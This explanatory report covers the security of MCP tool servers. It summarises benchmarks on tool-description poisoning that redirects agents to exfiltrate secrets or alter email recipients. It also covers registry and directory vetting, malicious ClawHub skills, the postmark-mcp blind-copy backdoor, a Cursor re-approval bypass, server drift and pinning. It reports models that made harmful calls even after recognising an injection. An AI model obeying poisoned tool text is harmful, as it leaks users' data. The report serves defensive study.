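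Wang and colleagues built the MCPTox benchmark from 45 real servers with 353 tools, using language models to help write 1,348 test cases. Each case paired a harmless user request with a tool that had a poisoned description. They placed this description in the system prompt beside the server's legitimate tools, then recorded which tools and arguments the model chose. An attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool for the harmful act.

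The average attack success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%. The lowest was 5.1%, for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered an argument in a call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, worked best, at 46.7% on average. These are probably harder for a model to notice because the user did want the call itself. Every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases.

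MCPTox counts calls the model chose, whether or not a host would have carried them out, which may overstate the harm. But it also counts a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failed attack, which may understate it. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures, and in many of them the hostile text had clearly affected the model.

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence on reasoning is fairly strong, since turning it on raised the rate for Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8% and also raised the rates for the three larger Qwen3 models. The evidence on size is weaker because the rate did not rise steadily with parameter count. With reasoning on, it was 41.8% at 8 billion parameters, 27.1% at 14 billion, 58.5% at 32 billion and 50.6% at 235 billion.

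Shaikh and Montaruli ran a larger test in July 2026 and published it in November. They wanted to know whether frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build hosts, add any protection of their own. They combined eleven frameworks, and one direct connection to a model without a framework, with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

In each run, the agent had an honest server with tools for files and web requests, and a malicious server with a poisoned tool. The researchers planted a secret in a shared folder and gave the agent a harmless task. Unlike MCPTox, the test carried out the agent's tool calls. The researchers logged anything that reached a web server they controlled, so they could compare what the agent tried to do with what happened.

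The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 combinations that produced a verdict, or 22.9%. The evidence for these successes varied in strength:

- In 1,371 cases the agent made a call that served the attack, but the researchers' web server recorded no contact.
- In 487 cases the agent contacted the web server without delivering the secret.
- In 255 cases the secret arrived.

Confirmed theft therefore occurred in less than 3% of all combinations. This figure understates the danger because 1,067 of the calls without contact went to tools on the malicious server. The test version of that server only recorded the calls, but a real attacker running it would have received whatever the agent put in them.

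No framework had a deliberate defence, so the 22.9% figure does not measure the benefit of having one. Attacks succeeded 25.3% of the time over the bare connection, and between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in eight of the eleven frameworks. The other three differed for reasons unrelated to the text's content. Pydantic AI (16.6%) rejects servers that reuse an existing tool name, which blocked some scenarios before the model saw them. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call, although the model still requested it. smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as program code and checks calls only lightly.

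The choice of model mattered far more. The table gives a selection of the 18.

| Model | Successful attacks | Combinations with a verdict | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
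| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The newer Claude models resisted hijacking much better than the older ones, which seems inconsistent with the idea that capability makes models easier to hijack. But the attack success rate for Mistral's models doubled from one generation to the next. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much effort each company puts into safety training, although they did not measure that effort. The averages hardly changed between frameworks, but individual models were still affected. The rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups.

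### Who is supposed to check the text

Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of the eleven frameworks and found that all of them pass tool descriptions to the model without checking the content. They reported five problems to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. In their replies, the organisations in effect described different trust models.

LangChain, whose framework is the most downloaded of the eleven, replied that its library should pass on exactly what the server supplies and is the wrong place for validation. Maintainers of MCP's software kit responded to a report about changed descriptions by saying that the host's review of tool calls provides the protection. Microsoft said that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that its AutoGen framework "explicitly documents MCP servers as trusted". deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, expects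 users to vet an outside server as they would any other outside service, and agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

Each position makes sense for a library whose maintainers cannot know how people will use it. But together they mean that unless a developer who installs a framework and a popular server adds a check on the text, the only check is the model's own judgement. Microsoft's assumption also does not cover the GitHub case, in which the attacker controlled no server.

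### Training models to rank their sources

Developers try to make the model resist redirection by teaching it that some sources outrank others. Broadly, they train it on conversations in which a lower-ranking source contradicts a higher-ranking one, and reward it for following the higher-ranking one. The application labels each message with its source, so a provider cannot give its text the user's rank by claiming to be the user, although the model may still act as if the claim were true.

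The Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, sets out the ranking in detail. In the version of 27 October 2025, the document's own root rules come first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and default guidelines. Tool messages are below all of these, at a level called "No Authority". To decide what to follow, the model should proceed roughly like this:

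1. It collects the instructions in the Model Spec and in the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages.
2. It gives each instruction the rank of the place it came from.
3. It drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one, that a later message of the same rank replaces, or that looks like a mistake.

Instructions in a tool result never enter the first step unless someone with authority delegates it to them. A user can do so by asking the assistant to follow the steps on a company web page, but this delegated authority has limits. If an attacker has altered the page to tell employees to switch off a login protection, OpenAI says the assistant should point out the suspicious steps and ask the user to confirm them.

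Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses fewer ranks and relies more on judgement. It distinguishes principals, the parties on whose behalf Claude acts, from everyone and everything else. It classes tool results, along with documents and search results, as "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information rather than commands. For example, if a user shares an email that contains a request, Claude should consider the request when working out what the user wants, but should not carry it out simply because the email contains it.

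The two companies agree that a tool result has no authority to instruct an agent. Anthropic also addresses the separate question of whether the result is accurate. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should be more sceptical of unreliable websites.

Tool descriptions are harder to place in either scheme. The Model Spec says that a system or developer message lists the available tools and their documentation. If an application copies a third party's description into that message as plain text, the description appears to get the developer's authority, which ranks above the user's. The application could mark the description as untrusted text, which has no authority, but the model needs to follow the parts that explain how to call the tool. Anthropic's list of conversational inputs includes "other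 content" that a principal provides, which might cover tool descriptions, but the list does not name them.

This may be part of why tool poisoning works. The ranking was designed around who speaks in a conversation, but a tool description is a third party's text delivered inside the developer's message. Neither ranking has a level for the narrow authority a provider needs over calls to its own tools.

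Both documents describe intentions, and *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the text. The cross-framework study gives some evidence of how closely they match. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 combinations, citing the poisoned description. A year earlier, no model in MCPTox had refused even 3% of the time. But in four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

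A supplier's filters can also provide some of the protection around a model. Most of the missing verdicts for Claude Fable 5 occurred because a content filter stopped the exchange before the model produced any output. Shaikh and Montaruli reasonably left these cases out of the model's 0.4% figure, but a host that reaches the same model without the filter may not get the same behaviour.

### Why a low average is not a guarantee

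A success rate of 1.5% sounds close to safe, and for an honest mistake it might be. An attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 78% chance of at least one success, compared with about 33% if each has a 0.4% chance. An attacker can make a hundred attempts with little effort through a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers or a public repository that accepts reports.

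The outcomes of real attempts are correlated, probably in a way that helps the attacker. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole test twice and got the same verdict for 93.5% of the combinations of model, framework and attack. If each model failed at random at its own average rate, the two runs would have agreed only about 70% of the time. So most failures seem to be tied to particular combinations. An attacker who finds a text that works can expect it to keep working against other people with the same set-up.

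A provider with many users sends the same poisoned description to all of them. Depending on which text the attacker chose, almost none or almost all of the users on that model could lose data. A rate of 1.5% across 45 scenarios therefore does not imply that 1.5% of users will lose data.

Averages also mix attacks that rarely work with attacks that often do. In the cross-framework test, instructions hidden in unusual characters failed all 209 times, while one class of attacks on a call's arguments succeeded 51.9% of the time. The weak attacks lower the average, but an attacker has no reason to use them.

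A low attack success rate can also come from a model's limitations. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox, one of the highest rates in that study, and 3.6% of the time in the cross-framework study, one of the lowest. The attacks, the software and perhaps the exact version of the model differed, so the studies do not contradict each other. But Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model completed its task without an attack. A model that struggles to use tools in a given set-up will also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions, and would count as resistant in the test.

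They also suggest that the models that did best may have met these attacks in training, since the 45 scenarios derive from published techniques, so a low rate could partly reflect familiarity. Attackers who adapt their text to the target succeed more often than fixed tests suggest. Shaikh and Montaruli cite an adaptive method that succeeded 2.13 times as often as static attacks, and a survey that identified six root causes of attacks getting past published defences.

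The results are still useful for choosing a model, since a rate of 0.4% is much better than one of 49.7% and the difference slows an attacker down, but they are a weak basis for putting an unfamiliar provider's text in the same context as a mailbox. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, no model supplier contractually guarantees resistance to injection. A model update could also raise or lower the rate, and none of the frameworks they examined could detect the change.

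## Checking a provider before it is connected

Before a host connects to a tool server, someone can check who published it, what its code does and what its tool descriptions contain. Most users do none of this themselves and rely on a registry, a directory's reviewers or a scanner. Each gives different evidence. For example, a registry can show that a calendar company published a server even if nobody has read the server's code.

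### Owning a name in the official registry

The official MCP Registry, still in preview, is a public catalogue of tool servers. Each entry contains a server's name, a short description, and its web address or the location of its package. The code stays in package registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python).

The Model Context Protocol registry only lets publishers use names that match an account or domain they control. According to its documentation, a developer who logs in through GitHub as alice can publish under names beginning `io.github.alice/`. The owner of example.com can publish under `com.example` by putting a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, then signing a timestamp with the matching private key. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish in its name. The registry previously accepted ordinary members, any of whom could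 have overwritten the organisation's entries.

This check proves that the publisher controlled the account or domain when they logged in. It stops a stranger from publishing as example.com, but someone who registers a similar-looking domain can pass it for that domain.

A second check ties the registry name to the package. According to the MCP Registry guide, the name must appear in the `package.json` file of an npm package, the README of a PyPI package, or a label on a container image. Publishers cannot add the name to a package they do not control, so this prevents them from listing other people's packages as their own.

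For container images, the check could be bypassed until version 1.7.9 of the registry's software. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, the registry skipped the comparison if the site hosting the image replied that it was receiving too many requests. Any logged-in publisher could then link their name to an image they did not control. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* notes that the registry treated a failed lookup as an error for every other package type.

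### What the registry leaves out

The Model Context Protocol registry does not scan servers for security problems. Scanning is left to the package registries and to the marketplaces that copy the registry's entries, and hosts are expected to use those marketplaces instead of reading the registry directly. When the registry was being planned in 2025, a maintainer told Socket, a software security company, that code scanning and measures against tool poisoning would have to wait until after the first version.

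The MCP Registry moderation policy advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but they leave up servers with known vulnerabilities. A removed entry usually stays readable with its status set to "deleted", so a marketplace that ignores the status could keep offering the server.

The registry also leaves out tool definitions, because its format has no field for them. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the entire registry as of August 2026 and found no definitions in its 72,606 version records, which covered 21,643 servers. A marketplace that copies an entry must therefore connect to the server or search its code to find the definitions, which a model will read. Kraishan searched the code of 13,051 repositories and recovered 69,027 tool declarations from only 4,238 of them.

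### Review for Anthropic's directory

Anthropic keeps a directory of tool servers, which it calls connectors, and labels each one by how closely Anthropic has reviewed it. It automatically scans each submitted connector for compliance with its policy and lists it as Community by default. It may later choose the connector for Verified review, in which reviewers test whether each tool works. Users can also add any server by its address as a Custom connector, which Anthropic has not reviewed.

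Anthropic chooses connectors for the closer review by how useful they seem to be to Claude's users. A little-used connector that reads mailboxes might never get that review, even though a Community connector's tools have the same access as any others the user connects. Verified status means that the tools passed tests of quality and compatibility and that the connector met the policy at the time. Anthropic says it "isn't a security audit". *Connector verification*, an older version of Anthropic's page, described these connectors as reviewed "for quality and security", so some users may think the label means more than it now does.

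The rules on tool descriptions cover several of the attacks in the previous section. Anthropic rejects descriptions that contain hidden instructions, interfere with other tools, or tell Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere or use software the user did not request. The fact-of-the-day server's hostile description in the WhatsApp demonstration would have broken these rules, but the server showed a harmless description at installation.

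Developers must also put reading and writing in separate tools and label each tool accordingly. Claude can run read-only tools without asking the user to approve every call, so if a tool that writes is mislabeled as read-only, the user may not get a chance to stop a call.

Anthropic's policy makes developers responsible for verifying that they control the services their software connects to, but does not require the DNS or website proof that the official registry uses. So a listing in the directory is better evidence about a server's descriptions than a registry entry is, but may be weaker evidence about who owns its domain.

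### Review for OpenAI's directory

OpenAI distributes tool servers in packages called plugins, which can also contain skills, written instructions that teach a model how to do a task. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes the process for a plugin with a remote tool server:

1. The developer verifies their identity as an individual or a business.
2. The developer puts a token from OpenAI at a set address on the server's domain, which proves control of the domain.
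3. OpenAI scans the server and stores what it advertises, including tool names, descriptions, input formats, annotations and server instructions.
4. The developer supplies a test account if users need to sign in, five test cases in which the plugin should work, three in which it should decline, and a video of the tests.
5. OpenAI's review team tests the plugin and approves or rejects it.

The first two steps give OpenAI a verified domain and a verified person or company to hold responsible. The testing is less reliable for catching a dishonest provider, because the developer writes the test cases and creates the account that the reviewers use. The server could return clean results to that account and different ones to everybody else.

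OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit descriptions and other metadata that seek secrets, conceal behaviour or influence how the model uses other plugins. They also prohibit general-purpose tools that can run operations the developer has not listed separately. Such a tool would let a provider add functions that reviewers never see. OpenAI also says that annotations do not grant permission, so a read-only label does not replace the host's own access checks.

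OpenAI approves a tool's definitions and keeps a copy of them, but the tool runs on the provider's live server, whose software OpenAI does not copy. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, providers can change live tool results without a new review as long as the server still fits its published definitions. For a calendar plugin, OpenAI has therefore checked the calendar tool's description but not most of the entries the tool will return.

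### Signatures and source code

A package signature proves that the holder of a particular private key approved an exact set of files and that nobody has altered them since. This protects users from a tampered download, but not from a dishonest developer, who can sign malicious code.

According to Kraishan, the MCP ecosystem largely lacks signatures, proof of origin and automated malware review, so a host that refused all unsigned servers would have few left to use. Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan*, the documentation of an open-source project, describes a policy that can let unsigned servers load and that counts how often this happens.

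There is often nothing to sign for a remote server. StackOne, which sells integrations for agents, points out that a remote server has no package, only a web address that the client connects to. A signed local package can also run different code for two people who install the same files, if it accepts any version of the other software it depends on.

Reviewing a tool's source code can reveal problems that checking its signature cannot, such as a weather tool that reads password files. The NSA advises organisations that audit code to apply their strictest review to MCP servers. It also recommends choosing projects that are still maintained.

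Many servers cannot get this kind of review because their code is unavailable. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 servers, or 66.3% of the registry, and another 2,548 pointed to repositories that no longer existed. Published code is also weaker evidence about a remote server, because users cannot easily tell whether the provider is running the published version.

People who can't review code may judge a project by its popularity, which is a poor guide. Kraishan compared each server's number of GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, with the number of problems a scanner found. The rank correlation was 0.008, or practically zero. Serious findings were least common in the most popular tenth of servers, at 7.5%, and most common in the second-least popular tenth, at 18.6%, but there was no steady trend between them. When Kraishan accounted for size and age, popular servers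 did have somewhat fewer serious findings. Star counts alone don't show this because popular projects also tend to be larger, and larger projects have more findings.

### Automated scans

Scanners can check far more servers than people can. MCP Gateway Registry's *MCP Security Scanner*, for instance, describes a registry that runs three open-source scanning tools on servers, agents and skills. The value of a clean result depends on what the scanner looks for and how often it is wrong, which few published scans report.

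Kraishan measured how often a scanner's findings were correct by checking 42 findings by hand in each of seven categories. The scanner used 31 text patterns in eight categories. Overall, 165 of the 294 findings (56%) were correct, but the table shows that this share varied widely between categories. The last column multiplies the share of servers flagged by the share of findings that were correct, to remove the estimated false alarms.

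| Problem | Correct findings out of 42 | Servers flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 39 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| User's access token passed to another service | 33 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Network access without authentication | 30 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Unchecked outgoing requests | 30 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 16 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Overly broad permissions | 10 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
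| Injection of system commands | 7 | 1.06% | 0.18% |

The scanner did well when a problem was visible in a single line, such as a missing version number, but badly when the danger depended on what the program did with a value later. An organisation could reasonably block a server automatically for a single-line problem, but would need someone to look at the code before acting on a finding that depends on how a value is used later.

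The eighth category was tool poisoning, and the scanner found none. Kraishan calculates an upper limit of 0.027% for 14,353 servers, which is probably too low because the detector works on tool definitions, and Kraishan recovered these from only 4,238 repositories. For 4,238, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.09%. Both limits assume that the detector would recognise poisoning, but Kraishan had no findings to check and so could not measure the detector's accuracy. Kraishan acknowledges that the detector would miss disguised instructions.

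The result is still very different from the 5.5% that Hasan and colleagues reported. The two studies used different servers and different tools. Much of the gap may come from what each scanner counted as poisoning, since Kraishan's patterns target overt instructions, such as telling the model to hide its actions from the user, and exclude harmless warnings. The census suggests that obvious poisoning is rare in the official registry, but it does not show how common subtle poisoning is.

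Even a perfect scanner of tool descriptions would miss harmful code. A server with accurate, harmless descriptions can return the right weather forecast and, in the same call, send the user's login keys to an attacker. Detecting this requires inspecting the program's code or monitoring the program as it runs.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is a public marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In early 2026 the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. It linked 335 of them to a single campaign. The skills looked professional, and their detailed documentation told users to install another program first. That program was malware that stole passwords and other data.

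To publish a skill at the time, a publisher needed only a GitHub account at least a week old. An attacker could meet this requirement by opening an account and waiting a week. The check linked each skill to an account but did not establish whether the account's owner was honest. Scanning the skill's own code would also have been of limited use, because the malware was hosted elsewhere and the user installed it by following the documentation.

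ClawHub now publishes security checks for each skill. For example, its page for *mcp-registry*, a skill that searches the official registry, describes the skill as apparently safe and reports no problems in its code, although results from the malware service VirusTotal were still pending. The page also warns users to vet any tool server the skill helps them set up. The skill's rating does not cover those servers, so a safe skill can still lead an agent to an unsafe server.

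### Attested tool-server admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) combines several of these checks into one procedure that the host enforces without changing the protocol's messages. Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without giving the model every tool Google offered.

1. Somebody the operator trusts signs a short clearance statement for the server. It contains the server's identity, its publisher and the most sensitive level of data it may handle. The server publishes the statement at a fixed web address.
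2. The host fetches the statement and looks up the signer's public key in its trust root, a stored list of keys that the operator has approved. The list also records which levels each key may vouch for. The host locks it after start-up, so that nobody can add a key while the agent is running.
3. The host confirms that the key has not expired and may vouch for the stated level, then verifies the signature. Any change to the statement after signing makes this fail.
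4. The host compares the server's clearance with the level it requires. If the statement lists particular web hosts, the server must also be on one of them.
5. When the model requests a tool, the host checks the clearance again and looks for the tool on a closed list for that server. It refuses anything else before sending a message, even if the server advertises the tool.
6. The host records each decision in a log. Each entry depends on a fingerprint of the one before it, so that a later change to an old entry breaks the chain.

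Each clearance level has a rank. In the default scheme, public data has rank 0, internal data 1, confidential data 2 and restricted data 3, with two higher levels above these. A server with level *s* meets a required level *r* if

*rank(s) ≥ rank(r)*

A server cleared for internal data (level 1) would therefore fail if the host required clearance for confidential data (level 2). The comparison is exact, but the level is only as reliable as the person who signed the statement. A valid signature proves only that an approved signer vouched for the server at that level, so the provider could still mishandle confidential data.

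Strict mode refuses a server that fails these checks. In a more permissive mode, the host gets a warning and may go ahead anyway.

The Gmail case also shows how much the design depends on providers publishing clearance statements. Google doesn't publish one for Enclawed to verify, and Metere says public servers generally don't yet. Instead of checking a statement from the server, Enclawed uses a signed extension that it ships, which registers Google's address and a list of permitted tools. The agent can search email threads and create drafts, but the host refuses a request to delete everything. An operator can reasonably decide to accept Enclawed's extension in place of a statement from Google, but the extension is not evidence that Google supplied.

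Metere tested the procedure with attacks that a language model generated. The host refused all 27,025 distinct tool names that were not on the list and all 14,378 distinct forged statements. Because the host compares tool names exactly and the attacking model had no approved signing key, these results mainly show that the software applies its rules correctly. The smaller test suite exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which had not tied a statement to a particular web host.

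Metere states that the design does not stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its permitted tools, inspect the content that crosses the connection, or detect later changes to a tool's behaviour or definition. Separate clearances for individual tools and a way to revoke a compromised signing key are future work.

Together these exclusions allow much of the prompt injection described in the previous section. The closed list controls which tools the model can call, but the model can still read the server's descriptions. If an operator had admitted both servers in the WhatsApp demonstration and allowed the sending tool, no step would have stopped the theft of the messages.

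### One moment, and mostly identity or code

All of these checks show only what a server was like when it was reviewed. Anthropic warns that developers can change their tools after review, and Kraishan found that about half of the servers with more than one published version had changed what they advertised. An approval can therefore be out of date even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

A server can return new content with every call, even if the server itself never changes. GitHub's official server would probably have passed every check in this section before the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, because the attack came through a stranger's report that had not yet been written. A host can make trial calls before approving a server, as in a design called MCPShield, but these sample only what the server returns to that caller on that day.

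## When a provider changes after approval

Drift is any change in a server's definitions or behaviour after approval, whether malicious or not. A rug pull is drift in which the provider turns harmful. Most of the drift researchers have measured is probably ordinary maintenance, which makes a rug pull harder to spot.

### Registry entry, definition and behaviour

A server can change in three places, and a change in one might not show up in the others. The table gives examples for a calendar server.

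| What changes | Harmless example | Harmful example |
|---|---|---|
| The registry entry | The company moves its server to a new web address | An attacker takes over the account and lists the address of a different server |
| The tool definition | The provider explains the date format more clearly | The provider adds an instruction about the user's mail tools |
| Behaviour behind an unchanged definition | The provider fixes a time-zone bug | The server starts sending a copy of every event to an outsider |

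*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists five forms of rug pull: a swapped description, a redirected address, a backdoor in the code, a compromised dependency, and a series of small changes that each look harmless. Only the swapped description is certain to change the tool's definition.

A change can also do damage unintentionally. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares releases of real servers. If an agent uses version 1.3.0 of GitHub's server to create a repository and gives only a name, the repository is public. Version 1.4.0 makes it private. The newer default is safer, but a model given the new definition may leave out the privacy setting. If the provider then rolls back to the old version, that omission will make the user's code public.

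In that case, the definition at least differed between versions. DBHub, a server for databases, changed its behaviour without changing its definition. Version 0.22.2 let a call alter the database in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 blocked the same call in all five test runs. A user who moved back to the older version would lose this protection, and comparing the definitions would not reveal the change.

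### The postmark-mcp package

Companies use Postmark to send email. In September 2025 somebody published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, copying the code of Postmark's own tool server from GitHub. According to Koi, the security company that disclosed the case, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email the server sent to the package developer's address.

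Koi described a tool with a long good record and 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that 300 organisations were using the package and losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the harmful version on 17 September, and that the package had 1,643 downloads in total. The fifteen good releases therefore spanned only about two days. The number of releases is weak evidence of a long history, because a developer can publish fifteen in an afternoon.

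Postmark said it had no involvement and had never published its server on npm. Checking the publisher's identity before installation could have exposed the package even while its code was clean. Users who had pinned version 1.0.15 would also have been protected, unlike those who accepted each new release automatically.

Comparing tool definitions would probably not have helped, since Koi reports that nothing else changed in version 1.0.16. The model had no sign of the theft either, because it requested an email and the server reported sending it. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but copies already installed kept working and sending out mail until users removed them.

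### An approval attached to a name in Cursor

A host can also undermine an approval by storing it badly. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) described such a flaw in the code editor Cursor. A Cursor project can include a configuration file listing tool servers, and each entry has a name, a command that starts the server, and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry the first time it appeared, then attached the approval to the name alone.

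Teams often share these files in a repository. A collaborator could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor ran the new command on the colleague's machine every time the colleague opened the project, without prompting for approval again.

MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official record, rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10. An attacker needed write access to the shared repository or to files on the user's machine. The record lists no known exploitation. Check Point, the researchers' company, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. When the researchers tested that version, any edit to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt.

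This attack worked because Cursor treated the user's approval of one command as covering any command that later appeared under the same name. It did not require a tool provider to turn dishonest.

### How often servers change

Three studies from 2026 measured drift. Two used the official registry and one sent repeated requests to running servers.

| Study | Population | Period and method | Main rates |
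|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti | 19,099 servers in the official registry | 120 observations over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026 | 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of their descriptions changed within 30 days |
| Kraishan | 8,900 registry servers with more than one version | Comparison of successive versions published from September 2025 to August 2026 | 51.1% changed what they advertised, and 4.2% moved to a different host |
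| Chen and colleagues | 59 read-only tools on 16 servers | The same requests repeated eleven times over 77 days | Seven tools changed their responses |

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, computed a fingerprint of each registry entry at each observation. A fingerprint is a short code, derived from a text, that changes whenever the text does. The descriptions in this study are the registry's summaries of whole servers, at most 100 characters long, not the tool descriptions that a model reads.

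Change was concentrated in a minority of servers. Among those that Bharti observed often enough, 75.2% never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. This makes it easy to overestimate how quickly a review goes out of date. On a typical day 1.465% of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share changed after 30 days would be

*1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%*

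The measured share was a third of that, because the same servers changed repeatedly. New servers changed most often. In a group that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

Kraishan found that 40.6% of servers with several versions had changed "silently", with the description or destination changing while every identifier stayed the same. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes rewritten descriptions, which 36.4% of the servers had. The 370 servers that moved to a different host are the closest thing in the data to a visible rug pull. Kraishan expects most were routine moves, but the registry gives users no way to tell a routine move from a takeover.

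The results of the two registry studies are closer than their main rates suggest. Kraishan's 51.1% covers only servers with more than one version. Across the whole registry, about 21% of servers changed, which is close to the quarter that changed during Bharti's 89 days, although the studies covered different periods and compared different fields.

Among the servers that changed in Kraishan's data, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. But the count appears to start when a server is published, not when a user installs it. Developers may have made many of these changes to correct a new listing before anyone relied on it.

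Neither registry study could measure how tool definitions change between versions, because the registry keeps no record of them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much they change. It compared early and latest versions of servers and found that, through ordinary development rather than attacks, providers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, looked at behaviour instead. They picked servers with reputable publishers that needed no login, installed exact versions, and recorded the responses to a fixed set of requests. The seven tools that later responded differently had three kinds of explanation:

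- Three weather tools returned new weather, as they should.
- Three tools changed the wording of their error messages after the researchers reinstalled the same versions. The servers depend on a checking library without specifying its exact version, and the reinstallation apparently brought in a different one.
- A tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation drifted steadily. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), its responses were at 0.10 after one day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 by day 55. Its recorded version never changed.

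None of the seven showed any sign of malice. The sample is small and leans towards careful publishers, so it is weak evidence of how common harmful drift is. It does show that pinning a server's version number does not prevent changes in what the server returns.

None of the three studies confirmed a rug pull, though only Chen and colleagues observed behaviour. If a host raises an alarm at every change, nearly all of its alarms will therefore probably be for harmless changes.

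### Pinning a definition

Pinning means storing a fingerprint of an approved version so that any later change is noticeable. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends it for tool definitions, because MCP's own tool listing has no such check. Users in effect approve a tool's name, and the provider can change everything else behind it. For a host, the procedure would be:

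1. The host fetches the complete definition: the tool's name, description, input format and annotations. It puts these in a standard order, so that a reshuffled list does not count as a change.
2. It computes a fingerprint with a hash function such as SHA-256. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different text that matches it.
3. Once the user or a reviewer approves the definition, the host stores the fingerprint together with the identity of the server.
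4. Whenever the host fetches the definition again, it recomputes the fingerprint and compares the two.
5. If they match, the host carries on. If they differ, it keeps the new definition out of the context and either blocks the tool or asks for a new approval.

The fifth step has to come before the model reads anything, since a poisoned description can influence an agent that never calls the tool. For the same reason, the host should treat a newly added tool as a mismatch. Storing the server's identity in the third step prevents a second server from inheriting the approval by offering a tool of the same name.

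Suppose a calendar server offers a tool that finds free hours. The letters in the table stand for fingerprints.

| Situation | What the server supplies | Stored | Computed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | The approved description and correct free hours | A | A | The host continues |
| The description changes | The old description plus a rule about the user's email | A | B | The host stops |
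| Only the result changes | The approved description, but a booked hour listed as free | A | A | The wrong hour reaches the model |
| The server was bad at the start | The description with the email rule, which the user approved | B | B | The host continues |

In the third case, the provider has changed something that the fingerprint does not cover. Hashing the results as well would not work, because a calendar's results are supposed to change. In the fourth case, the harmful rule was already present when the host took the first fingerprint, so pinning preserves the attack. The host would raise an alarm only if the provider later removed the rule, so the review before the first fingerprint has to catch it.

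Small differences in procedure can also cause false alarms. When Bharti compared stored fingerprints with freshly computed ones, 34 of 781 apparent mismatches came from spaces that one program removed and the other kept.

Developers can already use functions in a Vercel software kit, cited by Chen and colleagues, that fingerprint tool definitions and detect changes. *ETDI* (2025) explains that after approving a tool, clients typically do not fetch and verify its full definition again at each call, so a changed definition does not trigger a new approval prompt.

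In ETDI's own remedy, as *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) summarises it, the provider signs each definition and gives it a version identifier that cannot be reassigned. Any functional change needs a new signature and a new approval. This protects against an outsider who alters the definition on the way to the host. A provider that has turned dishonest can sign its own harmful version, so the user still has to review the change before approving it. If the provider changes only the code and not the definition, the old signature remains valid.

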